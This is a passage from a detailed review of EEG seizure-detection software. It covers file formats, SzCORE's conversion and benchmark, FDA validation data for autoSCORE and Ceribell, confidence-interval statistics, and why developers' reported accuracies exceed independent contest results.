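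As of late 2024, the group had also not yet written a DICOM format for long-term EEG monitoring, where seizure detectors are most useful. The Vienna clinic showed that long recordings can be stored without one, but their size is a problem. At two bytes per sample, a day of 19-channel EEG at 256 samples a second takes up about 840 megabytes before any video, and many systems record more channels at higher rates. The group is therefore waiting for better compression. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, says it was drafting a compression standard in contact with the group in 2025.

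Support among software makers was still uneven in 2026. NICE's *Software for electroencephalography (EEG) interpretation to support diagnosing epilepsy* (2026) describes five products that the institute, which advises the health service in England, was assessing. Only the description of Encevis mentions DICOM. BioEP, which estimates the likelihood of epilepsy from an EEG without visible spikes, needs EDF files, and the spike finder NeuroCenter EEG needs EDF+. Persyst 15 reads many formats, and autoSCORE is part of Natus's review program NeuroWorks.

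### One recording through SzCORE's conversion

SzCORE's scoring rules, described above, apply to any list of seizures, but its benchmark also requires the recording in a standard form. A hospital may instead have, for example, an hour of EEG from 25 scalp electrodes, sampled 512 times a second, with a reference electrode between two midline electrodes.

The hospital first exports the recording from the manufacturer's format to EDF. SzCORE, which Dan and colleagues developed at the Swiss university EPFL, does not help with this step, because the converters in EPFL's *Tools* start from EDF files in public collections. The next step is to select the 19 electrodes of the 10–20 system, rename them where necessary and put them in a fixed order of left side, midline, then right side.

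The conversion then replaces the original reference with the average of the 19 electrodes. If V₁ to V₁₉ are the voltages at the electrodes and R is the voltage at the reference, the file contains V₁ − R, V₂ − R and so on. Their average is the mean voltage minus R, and subtracting it from each channel removes R:

(V₁ − R) − (mean − R) = V₁ − mean

Recordings made with different references can therefore be compared directly. Finally, the converter resamples the signal to 256 Hz and saves it as EDF in a BIDS folder.

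The detector reads this file and returns a plain-text table with one row per seizure and tabs between the columns. Dan and colleagues define seven columns. If the detector finds one 35-second seizure that begins ten minutes into the hour, it might fill them in like this:

| Column | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| onset | Seconds from the beginning of the file to the seizure | 600.0 |
| duration | Length of the seizure in seconds | 35.0 |
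| eventType | Code for the kind of event | sz |
| confidence | How sure the program is, from 0 to 1 (optional) | 0.9 |
| channels | Where the seizure appears (optional) | all |
| dateTime | When the recording began | 2026-03-02 09:15:00 |
| recordingDuration | Length of the whole recording in seconds | 3600.00 |

The code "sz" means a seizure of unspecified type, and longer codes give the type where it is known. If the detector finds no seizures, it writes a single row labelled "bckg", for background, that covers the whole recording. The experts' annotations use the same format, so the scoring program can compare any detector with any reference. Researchers can also share a detector's output without sharing the patients' EEGs.

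### What the conversion loses

Resampling to 256 samples a second removes everything above 128 Hz. This has little effect on SeizureTransformer, which discards frequencies above 120 Hz, but it would affect a program that detects very fast oscillations. Dan and colleagues ask for original recordings of at least 256 samples a second. The Leuven collection and part of the Temple collection have slightly lower rates, and resampling them to 256 adds no information.

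If a hospital records from six extra electrodes, the file may list them after the standard 19, but they do not count towards the average, and a detector built for 19 channels will ignore them. If they sit low on the temples, where some seizures show most clearly, the detector may miss seizures that a neurologist would see.

With an average reference, a fault in one electrode affects every channel. If one loose electrode is off by 190 microvolts, the average of the 19 electrodes shifts by 10, and a false 10-microvolt signal of the opposite sign appears in the other 18 channels. Some Temple recordings lack one or more of the 19 electrodes, and SzCORE fills the missing channels with zeros. A network that has not learned that these zeros mark missing data may interpret them as a lack of brain activity in that area.

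Bipolar recordings can't be converted to an average reference. The public collection from a children's hospital in Boston, known as CHB-MIT, stores only differences between electrodes. In the usual bipolar layout, the midline electrodes form a separate chain, so their voltage relative to the rest of the head can't be recovered from the file. Dan and colleagues leave this collection in its original form, and a detector that needs the average reference can't use it as intended. Converting from an average reference to bipolar is easy, because subtracting one average-referenced channel from another gives the bipolar channel exactly.

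SzCORE does not fix filter settings, so differences between amplifiers remain after conversion. It also excludes devices with few electrodes, such as Ceribell's headband. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that promising wearable and under-the-skin recorders do not meet their electrode minimum, and they expect to add separate benchmarks for them. Until then, the framework cannot directly compare a bedside headband detector with a program for recordings that use a full set of electrodes.

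### Software that works only inside a review program

In the compliance row of its November 2024 FDA summary for autoSCORE 2.0, Holberg wrote "No standard data format available in the industry". Taken literally, this was out of date, because EDF was more than 30 years old and DICOM had had a format for routine EEG since 2020. The table has the same entry for encevis, whose maker, the Austrian Institute of Technology, helped to launch the Vienna project. That entry refers to the version of encevis that the FDA cleared in 2018, before DICOM covered EEG, and Holberg may have repeated the wording. The statement is still a fair description of the files that hospitals actually have.

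autoSCORE avoids the problem by leaving the files to another program. It has no screen of its own. A compatible review program sends it the EEG, the electrode labels and the patient's age and sex, and autoSCORE returns its markers and probabilities for that program to display. A doctor can't buy it separately. The arrangement spares staff an export step, but it depends on the review program labelling the electrodes correctly.

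The way a review program displays the results can also affect how useful they are. According to the FDA file, experts agreed with 83% of the markers to which autoSCORE gave a probability of 90% or more, compared with 67% of all markers. Holberg designed autoSCORE on the assumption that readers see the most probable markers first. If a review program lists markers by time instead, readers will lose some of the benefit of that ordering, even though the algorithm is the same.

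A hospital's choice of detector therefore depends largely on the EEG system it already owns, and it may have to replace that system to get a better detector. Commercial interests could narrow the choice further. Natus bought the remaining shares in Holberg in September 2025, according to Towards Healthcare, and HospiMedica's *AI Tool Automates EEG Analysis and Flags Clinically Relevant Abnormalities* (2026) reports that Natus has since added autoSCORE to its own software. The FDA file describes autoSCORE as working with any compatible system, but its owner now competes with the makers of other systems. A hospital that uses one of those systems should ask how long the integration will be supported and whether an update to the review program could break it.

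Standalone programs add to the clinician's work. With BioEP, a clinician uploads the EEG through a web portal, enters the patient's details and downloads a report, which takes up to 10 minutes. This is considerable, since NICE's draft *Software with artificial intelligence (AI)-derived algorithms to help interpret electroencephalograms (EEGs)*, published in June 2026, puts the review and reporting of a routine EEG at 20 to 30 minutes. NICE's clinical experts expected the largest time savings on recordings that last for days, but warned that software that does not integrate with the existing EEG system could cancel out those savings. NICE also wants to know how often each program fails to analyse a recording. Accuracy studies can hide this failure rate if they leave out such recordings.

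Ceribell largely avoids these difficulties by supplying the headband, the recorder and the software together. Its detector always receives the kind of signal it was built for, but hospitals can't run the detector on the EEGs they already have.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators accept these formats without requiring them. The FDA's clearance of autoSCORE includes the statement that no standard existed, and the regulation for electroencephalographs does not prescribe a file format. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires that devices used together work safely and reliably and that the instructions identify compatible equipment, but a manufacturer can meet both requirements with a proprietary interface. British law is no stricter. The health service in England asks about interoperability in its checklist for digital products, but the checklist is a condition of purchase and does not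 affect whether a company may sell the software.

Data in an open format may not satisfy a regulator. When the DICOM group and the ITU needed sample EEGs to test compression, Philips hesitated over a public collection, even though its licence allowed commercial use. Philips's representative said regulators expect a company to document that a dataset contains what its publishers claim. The delay was one reason the ITU's call for proposals was likely to slip into 2025.

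If every EEG system had to export complete DICOM or EDF files, hospitals could more easily change suppliers and test several detectors on the same patients. That requirement would not show whether a detector works well with different amplifiers and filters. Holberg's summary reports subgroup results by age, setting and part of the recording, but not by recording equipment. Regulators could ask for that breakdown now, without waiting for manufacturers to agree on a format.

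## Validation studies across several hospitals

Testing a detector at several hospitals can show whether its performance at one hospital holds with other patients, amplifiers and expert readers, but only if the researchers report enough detail for a reader to see the differences between hospitals. Seizure detection has had its own scale for judging such studies since 2018.

### Five phases of validation

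Beniczky and Ryvlin (2018), in *Standards for testing and clinical validation of seizure detection devices*, sort studies into phases 0 to 4 by four features: subjects, recordings, data analysis and alarms, and reference standard. They wanted the phase to show readers how strong a study's evidence is and to help regulators judge its quality.

| Phase | Kind of study | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
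| 0 | First study of a new method | That a signal may carry information about seizures |
| 1 | Proof of principle, often with few patients | That the method can work in favourable conditions |
| 2 | Test of a dedicated device, with known sources of bias | Approximate accuracy, probably on the high side |
| 3 | Prospective test at several hospitals, with real-time detection | Accuracy under supervised conditions |
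| 4 | Follow-up of people who use the device at home | Whether the device is practical and useful in daily life |

*Automated seizure detection using wearable devices*, a guideline by Beniczky, Wiebe and colleagues (2021), sets out the requirements for a phase 3 study. The study needs at least 20 patients from more than one hospital, with at least 30 seizures between them. A dedicated device must record continuously. The researchers must fix the algorithm and its threshold in advance and run the analysis during the recording, and experts must identify the seizures from video or video-EEG. Fixing the threshold in advance guards against the common error of trying several on the same recordings and reporting the best one, whose performance will partly reflect the peculiarities of those recordings.

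Few studies meet these conditions. Of the 28 that Beniczky and colleagues accepted as evidence, three were phase 3 and two were phase 4, with one study counted in both. The rest were phase 2. Research on detectors that use heart rate and similar signals was at an even earlier stage. *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection*, a review of 21 studies, put one in phase 2 and the others in phases 0 and 1. Ten of the 21 trained and tested their algorithm on the same data.

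Phase 3 results can still be imprecise. One of the three phase 3 studies tested a wrist-worn movement sensor on 20 patients. The sensor detected 35 of 39 tonic-clonic seizures (90%), but if the seizures were independent, its true sensitivity could be between about 76% and 97%. A phase 4 survey of 71 people who used the same sensor in daily life found a median sensitivity of 90% and a median of 0.1 false alarms a day. Seven of the 71 had stopped using it. Most of the patients in the phase 4 studies had severe epilepsy and intellectual disability and lived in residential care, so the results may not apply to people who live alone.

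### SCORE-AI and its test sets

The phases apply to seizure detectors, but much of the best evidence on EEG software concerns spikes and other abnormalities. In the largest study, which is the basis for autoSCORE, Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network called SCORE-AI on 30,493 routine EEGs annotated by 17 experts (*Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence*). The network separates normal from abnormal recordings and sorts the abnormal ones into the four types that autoSCORE uses. The patients were over three months old and not critically ill. According to *Big data research is everyone's research*, a report by an ILAE commission, the training EEGs came from two major centres.

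Tveit and colleagues tested the network on three other collections:

| Test set | EEGs | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Several centres | 100 | 11 experts |
| One centre | 9,785 | 14 experts |
| Comparison with older software | 60 | The patients' usual attacks, recorded on video-EEG |

SCORE-AI's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the type of abnormality. On the set of 60 EEGs, it detected epileptiform abnormalities with 88.3% accuracy (95% confidence interval 79.2% to 94.9%), significantly better than three older programs. According to NeurologyLive, the majority view of three human experts was 83.3% accurate on the same EEGs. The confidence intervals for the software and the experts overlap widely, so the study did not find a clear difference between them, though this does not establish that they are equally accurate.

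Reviews sometimes attach these figures to the wrong test set. Kahlon and colleagues credit the specificity of 90%, the sensitivity of 86.7% and the accuracy of 88.3% to "a representative multicentre test set", which is how the original paper describes the set of 100. This is a mistake, because no whole number of correct answers out of 100 gives 88.3%, whereas 53 out of 60 does. The difference matters because the set of 60 was used to measure how well the software separates patients with epilepsy from patients whose attacks have another cause, while the set of 100 was used to measure how well it agrees with experts about ordinary EEGs.

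The file on the first autoSCORE clearance, from the FDA, has more detail. Holberg reported five tests, three of which compared the software's verdict on each recording with the experts':

| | 16 hospitals | One hospital | Two hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 100 | 4,850 | 1,315 |
| Reference | Consensus of 11 experts | One expert's routine reading | One expert's routine reading |
| Sensitivity, any abnormality | 100% | 83.1% | 87.8% |
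| Specificity, any abnormality | 88.4% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Recordings with focal spikes | 23% | 4.3% | 14.5% |
| Precision, focal spikes | 65.4% | 35.8% | 64.8% |

Focal spikes come from one area of the brain. When the software reported them, it was right roughly two times in three in the first and last columns, but only about one time in three in the middle column, which covers a single hospital. The figure was lower there, even though specificity for focal spikes was highest at 95%, because only 4.3% of that hospital's recordings contained any. A hospital that does a lot of routine EEGs should expect results closer to the middle column.

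The set from 16 hospitals is the most varied and also the smallest, with about six recordings from each hospital. It included only 43 people under 22, too few to reveal a weakness in younger patients, and the software found every abnormal recording among them. In the set of 4,850, its sensitivity was 71.6% for that age group and 85.0% for older patients, and the confidence intervals were far apart. The set of 1,315 shows a similar gap. Holberg suggests in a footnote that the low share of abnormal recordings among younger patients, 16%, may have affected the result. A low share makes an estimate of sensitivity less certain but does not in itself lower the estimate.

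The reference standards also differ. In the two large sets, the reference was an expert's routine report, written with access to the patient's history, while the software received only age and sex. Some disagreements may therefore be cases where the history helped the expert, and others may be the expert's mistakes. A consensus of 11 experts removes most individual mistakes, which probably explains part of the higher sensitivity in the first column.

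The "hold-out" set consisted of 1,315 recordings that Holberg had kept out of training. A hold-out set is usually a portion of the development data, so the two hospitals may be the ones that supplied the training EEGs. If so, the study tested new patients from the same hospitals and was not an external validation.

MDedge reports that a separate group, Mansilla and colleagues, has since tested SCORE-AI on EEGs from 104 patients in another part of the world, recorded with different equipment, and that the software matched three blinded experts. Half of the recordings were normal. Of these 52, 14 contained harmless waves that resemble spikes, and the software wrongly called 4 of them abnormal, compared with 3 of the other 38. The difference could be due to chance, but these waves also lead human readers to wrongly diagnose epilepsy.

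Beniczky, who worked on both SCORE-AI and the phases of validation, said on a podcast that the software could stand in for experts in places that have none, according to The Hospitalist. The FDA cleared autoSCORE only as an aid to qualified readers, and none of the tests above involved a place without experts.

### The 80 long recordings behind autoSCORE 2.0

When Holberg extended autoSCORE to recordings longer than four hours, it ran a new validation on 80 recordings. Half came from long-term monitoring in hospital and half from patients at home, with each half split equally between adults and children. Holberg left out intensive care patients and newborns. Three experts judged each recording without seeing the software's output, and other experts reviewed the software's markers. Holberg told the FDA that it used fewer recordings than before because long ones take experts a lot of time to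 read.

The software found 63 of the 68 abnormal recordings, a sensitivity of 92.6%. It recognised 10 of the 12 normal recordings, a specificity of 83.3%, but with so few normal recordings the confidence interval runs from 58% to 100%. Holberg had aimed for four abnormal recordings to every normal one, to have enough of each type of abnormality. That is sensible for measuring sensitivity, but it inflates precision, which was 96.9%. Software that called every recording abnormal would have had a precision of 85%. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 30% of recordings are abnormal, precision would be about 70%.

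The software did less well on individual spikes. Experts accepted 705 of its 1,375 spike markers, or 51%, and more than 80% of its markers for abnormalities other than spikes. They checked only the first 36 minutes of each two-to-four-hour segment, so the figures are weak evidence of its accuracy in later hours, when patients may be asleep or electrodes may have come loose.

Holberg compared results by age, setting and part of the recording and found "no significant differences". With so few recordings, only a very large difference could have been statistically significant. For example, if each setting had 34 abnormal recordings and the software found 32 in hospital and 28 at home, sensitivity would be 94% in hospital and 82% at home, but the difference would not be significant on a standard test.

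Holberg gave the number of hospitals for each part of its first validation, but the summary for the second does not include one.

### Ceribell's pass marks and results

Ceribell's pass marks are 70% for the lower confidence limit of sensitivity and 0.446 an hour (10.7 a day) for the upper confidence limit of the false-positive rate. A detector with an observed sensitivity of 80% could therefore fail if the test included too few seizures to rule out a true sensitivity of 65%.

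The table gives the results at the lowest alert level, a seizure burden of 10%. They come from Innolitics' copies of the April 2025 file, on 1,701 patients aged one and over, and the November 2025 file, on 713 infants. The infants' ages are in weeks since the mother's last menstrual period, so a baby born on time is about 40 weeks at birth.

| Group | Patients | Seizure episodes | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False positives an hour (95% interval) |
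|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 years | 450 | 129 | 96.1% (88.4–99.3) | 0.270 (0.245–0.299) |
| 12–17 years | 392 | 77 | 87.0% (73.2–93.6) | 0.214 (0.192–0.239) |
| 18 and over | 859 | 140 | 95.7% (91.3–98.4) | 0.134 (0.125–0.145) |
| **All, April file** | 1,701 | 346 | 93.9% (90.0–96.5) | 0.176 (0.167–0.186) |
| 25–36 weeks | 155 | 76 | 88.2% (74.2–98.4) | 0.357 (0.281–0.458) |
| 37–44 weeks | 321 | 171 | 90.6% (83.9–94.8) | 0.153 (0.127–0.183) |
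| Over 44 weeks | 237 | 54 | 98.1% (91.2–100) | 0.219 (0.181–0.264) |
| **All, November file** | 713 | 301 | 91.4% (85.7–94.9) | 0.204 (0.180–0.230) |

Children aged 1 to 11 had about 6.5 false positives a day, compared with 3.2 for adults. A paediatric ward that relied on the overall rate would expect about four. The overall rate also depends on the mix of ages. Almost half of the patients were under 18, which would be unusual in general acute care, so Ceribell probably chose how many to take from each age group. However, the company writes that it applied no inclusion or exclusion criteria and that the data are therefore "fully representative" of the intended patients.

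Neither file gives the total hours of recording, so a reader can't calculate precision (the share of alerts that are correct) directly. The width of the interval for false positives per hour allows a rough estimate. If false positives occurred independently, an interval of 0.167 to 0.186 would need about 7,600 hours of recording, in which the software would have produced about 1,300 false positives. It found 325 of the 346 episodes, so about one alert in five would have been correct. False positives probably cluster in certain patients, in which case the recordings must have been longer and the share of correct alerts lower.

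Every age group in the April file passed at every alert level. In November, Ceribell applied the pass marks only to the infants as a whole, and two of the three age groups would have failed on their own. The most premature babies narrowly missed the limit for false positives, and the lower bounds of their sensitivity intervals were also too low, at 69.2% for the 50% alert level and 60.0% for the 90% level. For babies over 44 weeks, the lower bounds were 68.4% and 62.5%, which were also too low. The largest group, babies between 37 and 44 weeks, would have passed at every level.

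The groups that fell short mostly had observed sensitivities above 90%, so the usual cause was too few seizures. The false-positive rate in the most premature babies was more than twice that in babies born near term, and the intervals for the two groups do not overlap, so the difference is probably real. A neonatal unit with many very premature babies should plan for eight or nine false positives a day for each of them.

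### Why small groups give wide intervals

Continuous seizure activity, at a burden of 90% or more, was the rarest category in the infant data. The software found 31 of 34 such episodes, or 91.2%. With so few episodes, chance alone could easily have caused two more misses, which would have lowered the result to 85%.

The usual approximation for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of episodes. With p = 0.912 and n = 34, the margin is 9.5 points. With 340 episodes and the same sensitivity it would be 3 points, because ten times as much data narrows the interval only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. For the 34 episodes the approximation gives an upper limit of 100.7%, which is impossible, so statisticians use other methods when numbers are small or results are close to 100%.

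The exact method (Clopper–Pearson) finds the lowest and highest true sensitivities that are compatible with the observed count. It treats every episode as independent. Ceribell mostly used the bootstrap, which resamples whole patients, as Mohammadi and Zarei did, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The two methods can give very different answers:

| Group, continuous seizures | Found | Sensitivity | Interval in Ceribell's file | Exact interval |
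|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–36 weeks | 6 of 8 | 75% | 60–100% | 35–97% |
| 12–17 years | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100–100% | 69–100% |
| 37–44 weeks | 13 of 13 | 100% | 75–100% | 75–100% |
| All infants | 31 of 34 | 91% | 75–100% | 76–98% |
| Invented, for comparison | 310 of 340 | 91% | | 88–94% |

The interval of 100% to 100% for teenagers is an artefact. Because the software found every episode, every random sample of those episodes also gives 100%, however few there were. Ceribell corrected this in the November file by switching to the exact method for groups with a perfect score. Under that method, the teenagers' lower limit in the April file would have been 69.2%, just below the pass mark.

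The bootstrap is also unreliable for the eight episodes in the most premature babies. Ceribell's interval is much narrower than the exact interval, although allowing for several seizures in one baby should normally widen it. Detecting 6 of 8 episodes is compatible with a true sensitivity of 40%.

Applying the pass marks to the infants as a whole is partly justified. By the exact method, a group with ten or fewer episodes can't pass even if the software finds them all, so its result would depend on how many seizures the company had collected. But the pooled sensitivity mostly describes the babies near term, who supplied 171 of the 301 episodes at the lowest alert level, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence for the smaller groups. To collect 30 continuous episodes in the most premature group, at the rate in this test, Ceribell would need about 580 such babies instead of 155. It could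 also have claimed a narrower age range until it had those episodes.

### What each extra hospital adds

Adding patients from the same hospital narrows the confidence interval but doesn't show how the software performs elsewhere. Another hospital has different amplifiers and filters, which can change the signal in ways that conversion to a standard format does not undo. It also has different patients, and the focal spike results show how much that can affect precision. If its own staff supply the reference, the readers also have different training.

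Even good software can perform very differently across datasets, which an average can hide. *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales* (2025) reports that the spike detector SpikeNet2 had whole-recording AUCs of 0.958, 0.888 and 0.995 on three datasets. Given one abnormal and one normal EEG chosen at random, it would score the normal one as more abnormal about once in 200 times on the easiest dataset and once in nine on the hardest.

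Ceribell analysed its detectors' results by hospital in both 2025 files and reports "acceptable variation among subgroups", but it gives no figures, no definition of "acceptable" and no number of hospitals. That description could cover a large difference between hospitals. For example, if three hospitals supplied 90% of the seizures and the software found 95% of those, but only 70% of the seizures at a fourth hospital, the overall sensitivity would be 92.5%, close to Ceribell's actual result. The fourth hospital would have had about 35 episodes, enough to raise concern but too few to be certain that the software performed worse there.

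Ceribell has published results by hospital in the 2026 file on its review software, reproduced in Innolitics' *Ceribell Neurology Review Software* (2026). The file compares the software's artefact reduction with that of Persyst's software at three named hospitals. Ceribell's software improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 2.01 decibels more than Persyst's at Temple University Hospital and by 1.25 more at Stanford, but the difference at Massachusetts General Hospital was a negligible 0.05. The overall advantage of 1.12 decibels does not show this variation. The recordings listed for the three hospitals add up to 40, although the test used 120, and Ceribell does not explain the gap. For the detection of epileptiform abnormalities, the same file gives results by age but not by hospital.

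Ceribell calculated its confidence intervals by resampling patients, so they describe what to expect from more patients at the same hospitals. A hospital outside the study could get a result well outside the interval. Researchers need a reasonable number of hospitals to estimate how much hospitals differ, because each one counts as a single observation, however many patients it contributes.

It also matters whether the test hospitals had supplied training data. Ceribell states that none of the validation data went into training and calls the validation set completely independent. Its statement still leaves open the possibility that the algorithm was trained on other patients from the same hospitals, with the same equipment and staff.

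### Stored recordings and live trials

A retrospective study runs the software on existing recordings, while in a prospective study the researchers write the protocol before enrolling patients. All the validations by Holberg and Ceribell described above were retrospective, which is the practical choice for rare events. If 8% of comatose patients have seizures, a hospital would have to monitor about 250 of them to find the 20 with seizures that phase 3 requires. Stored recordings also make it easy to keep experts blind to the software's output and to test two programs on the same patients.

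The main weakness of these studies is selection, because they include only patients whose doctor ordered a recording and whose equipment worked. Ceribell reduced this problem by not applying exclusion criteria, so its adult data should include recordings from badly fitted headbands, but patients whose recording never started are still missing. The company says only that the infants had continuous monitoring in hospital, and doesn't name the equipment.

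In one prospective study that Beniczky and colleagues list, a muscle sensor detected all 29 tonic-clonic seizures in patients who wore it correctly, but 35 of 46 among all the patients the researchers had meant to monitor. The second result is closer to what a user would experience, while the first describes the algorithm.

*Automated detection of nocturnal motor seizures using an audio‐video system* describes a sound way to handle failures. Researchers at two Danish hospitals enrolled consecutive patients and analysed the signal in real time with a preset threshold. They left failed recordings out of the sensitivity calculation but included every patient and all the monitoring time in calculating the false alarm rate and the share of time the system did not work.

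Companies can also seek clearance with prospective trials. *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* describes a trial of a wrist-worn detector with a "fixed-and-frozen" algorithm at several epilepsy units. As with Ceribell's detector, the lower confidence limit for sensitivity had to reach 70%, but this detector also had to stay below two false alarms a day and pass separately in children and adults. The stricter limit on false alarms makes sense for a device that people wear every day, since each alarm may make a relative rush to help, whereas a nurse can check the EEG. Even so, allowing 10.7 false positives a day is lenient when a nurse has several monitored patients.

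A prospective study can still be small. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* reports a trial that followed all the phase 3 requirements and based its sample size on them. If researchers aim only for the minimum of 30 seizures, even a detector that finds all 30 has an exact 95% confidence interval for sensitivity with a lower limit of only 88%.

By these criteria, Ceribell's validations would not reach phase 3. They included far more than 30 seizures, and the company tested the detector on data it had not used for training, but it did not enrol patients prospectively or run the detector live. The studies therefore did not measure how soon alerts appeared after a seizure started. They also cannot show whether alerts improve care, which requires a different kind of trial.

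As a compromise, several of the phase 2 studies in the guideline enrolled patients prospectively and ran the algorithm on the recordings afterwards. Ceribell could do this fairly cheaply because its software already runs in hospitals. The company could fix one software version, include every patient connected at named hospitals after a set date, log the time of each alert, and have experts read the recordings later without seeing the alerts.

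## Research benchmarks compared with independent tests

Mohammadi and Zarei note that few published seizure detectors reach routine clinical use. Developers test most of them on a few public collections of recordings, and some report accuracies above 97%. In *SzCORE as a benchmark*, Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025) ran 28 detectors on recordings their developers had not seen, and the top-ranked program found 37% of the seizures.

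### The public recordings

EPFL's *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms* lists four public collections of scalp EEG, each with at least 10 patients and 100 hours of recording. The table adds the private Danish set from the contest. Its last column gives the F1 score that a hypothetical detector would get on each collection if it always found 60% of the seizures and made eight false detections a day.

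| Collection | Patients | Hours | Seizures | Seizures per day of recording | F1 of the invented detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple University Hospital | 675 | 1,476 | 4,029 | 66 | 70% |
| Siena | 14 | 128 | 47 | 8.8 | 48% |
| CHB-MIT, Boston | 23 | 982 | 198 | 4.8 | 37% |
| Danish contest set (private) | 65 | 4,360 | 398 | 2.2 | 23% |
| SeizeIT1, Leuven | 42 | 4,211 | 182 | 1.0 | 13% |

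The detector is equally good in every row. It makes about 39 correct and 8 false detections a day on the Temple recordings, but 1.3 correct and 8 false on the Danish recordings, so its precision falls from 83% to 14%. Real detectors follow roughly the same pattern. EventNet, a published network trained on Temple data, had an F1 score of 53% on Siena, 22% on SeizeIT1 and 14% on the Danish set.

Seizures are so frequent in the Temple collection because its makers searched the hospital's archive for recordings likely to contain them, using clinical notes and the output of existing detection software. The selection therefore probably favours seizures that software can already find. EPFL describes all four collections as annotated by medical specialists, but according to *LookAroundNet*, trained undergraduates marked the Temple seizures. CHB-MIT contains recordings of children and young people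 whose doctors had withdrawn their antiseizure drugs to record seizures before possible surgery. The Siena patients stayed in bed as much as possible. SeizeIT1 is the closest to ordinary long-term monitoring, with about four days per patient, but Mohammadi and Zarei report that its owners no longer share it.

### How near-perfect scores arise

The highest scores come from an easier task. Kahlon and colleagues cite a network that was 99.9% to 100% accurate at telling recordings made during seizures from recordings made between them. It was tested on two small collections, Bonn and New Delhi, in which the two kinds were already separated. *From epilepsy seizure classification to detection* (2026) calls this task classification and shows that programs perform very differently when they have to find seizures in a continuous recording. Bonn is also widely used, appearing in 89 studies in one 2023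 review that Dan and colleagues cite, compared with 20 for CHB-MIT.

Testing on selected clips can overstate a program's performance, even when the clips come from a dataset of continuous recordings such as CHB-MIT. *Attention-Enhanced Dual-Branch ConvNeXt-BiLSTM Network for Subject-Independent EEG Seizure Detection* reports 97.5% accuracy and an F1 score of 96.6%, with each test patient left out of training. Together, these figures imply that correctly marked seizure windows made up about 35% of all test windows. If the errors were split evenly between missed seizure windows and false alarms, sensitivity would be about 97% and specificity about 98%. In the complete recordings, *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) found seizure activity in only 0.456% of 30-second units. At that frequency, with the same sensitivity and specificity, fewer than one in five marked windows would be correct, and F1 would be about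 31%.

The second cause is data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with EEG-like data from 30 people, 15 in each of two classes, with 20 short stretches per person. A classifier got 97.0% of the stretches right when they were shuffled at random between training and test sets, but 71.0% when it was tested on each person in turn after training on the others.

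Each person in that example belongs to one class, so a classifier that recognises the person also knows the answer. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) warns that this can happen because EEG signals carry strong personal signatures. Seizure detection is a little different, since the same patient supplies both seizures and normal stretches. But one patient's seizures tend to look alike, and *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) points out that stretches recorded close together share slow drifts, electrode contact and background brain state. If five-second windows overlap by half, a random split also leaves many test windows sharing half their signal with a training window.

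Developers can prevent data leakage between patients' training and test recordings by keeping all of a patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set. The 24 folders in CHB-MIT come from 23 children, because chb21 is a later session of the patient in chb01. A developer who leaves out one folder at a time will therefore test twice on a patient whose other recordings were used for training, though this should change the average only slightly. EPFL allows training on the test patient for software meant to adapt to one person, provided that the training recordings come first. Leakage can also occur when developers use the test data to choose features or tune settings, and readers are unlikely to detect this from a published score.

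Developers also choose which measure to report. *NeurDuo-EEG* found that knowing which CHB-MIT recordings contain a seizure accounts for most of the AUC but almost none of the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of sensitivity. *B[FM]²* (2026) compares 13 networks on the Siena recordings. The network with the highest AUC, 0.908, has a precision–recall area of 0.487.

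These problems were well known before the contest. In 2024, the review *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* called for standard measures that reflect what clinicians need. It cited a detector that had a delay of only 0.3 seconds but found 42% of seizures and made almost six false alarms a day. It also warned that frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore the real ones. *Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE* then rebuilt three published programs and scored them by the common rules. They had more than 90% sensitivity but only 10% to 40% precision, and the results differed markedly from those their developers had published.

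### The 2025 SzCORE challenge

Dan and colleagues accepted entries from 1 December 2024 to 16 February 2025. Teams sent their trained programs as sealed software packages, which the organisers ran, so no team handled the test recordings. Nineteen teams sent 30 programs, two of which did not run. The recordings came from 65 patients, eight of them children, at the epilepsy monitoring unit of the Filadelfia Danish Epilepsy Centre in Dianalund. The unit recorded each patient for between 18 and 98 hours, using the same model of amplifier throughout.

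The table shows some of the results alongside the F1 scores that developers had reported for their own programs. The developers chose the test data for those scores, often using a portion of the training collection.

| Program | Developers' own F1 | F1 in the contest | Sensitivity | Precision | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer (winner) | none given | 32% | 37% | 29% | 1.34 |
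| S4Seizure, version 2 | 62–70% | 27% | 30% | 25% | 2 |
| S4Seizure, version 1 | 62–70% | 27% | 49% | 19% | 7 |
| S4Seizure, version 3 | 62–70% | 22% | 56% | 14% | 13 |
| EventNet | 22–52% | 14% | 60% | 8% | 20 |
| Random Forest | 80% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 1 |
| ConvNet | 80–90% | 3% | 75% | 1% | 163 |
| STORM | 76% | 2% | 99% | 1% | 290 |

Nearly all the developers had overestimated their programs' performance. Dan and colleagues suggest that the Danish recordings are harder because they include children and patients who could move around with portable equipment. The rarity of seizures must also explain part of the gap, as with the hypothetical detector above. It cannot explain ConvNet's 163 false positives a day, which would be unacceptable on any ward. ConvNet and Random Forest were trained only on CHB-MIT, which contains recordings from 23 young patients at one hospital.

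The three versions of S4Seizure differ only in their threshold. Versions 1 and 2 have the same F1 score, but one detects 49% of seizures with seven false positives a day, while the other detects 30% with two. An intensive care unit and a clinic reviewing finished recordings might well choose differently between them, and the F1 score would not help either decide.

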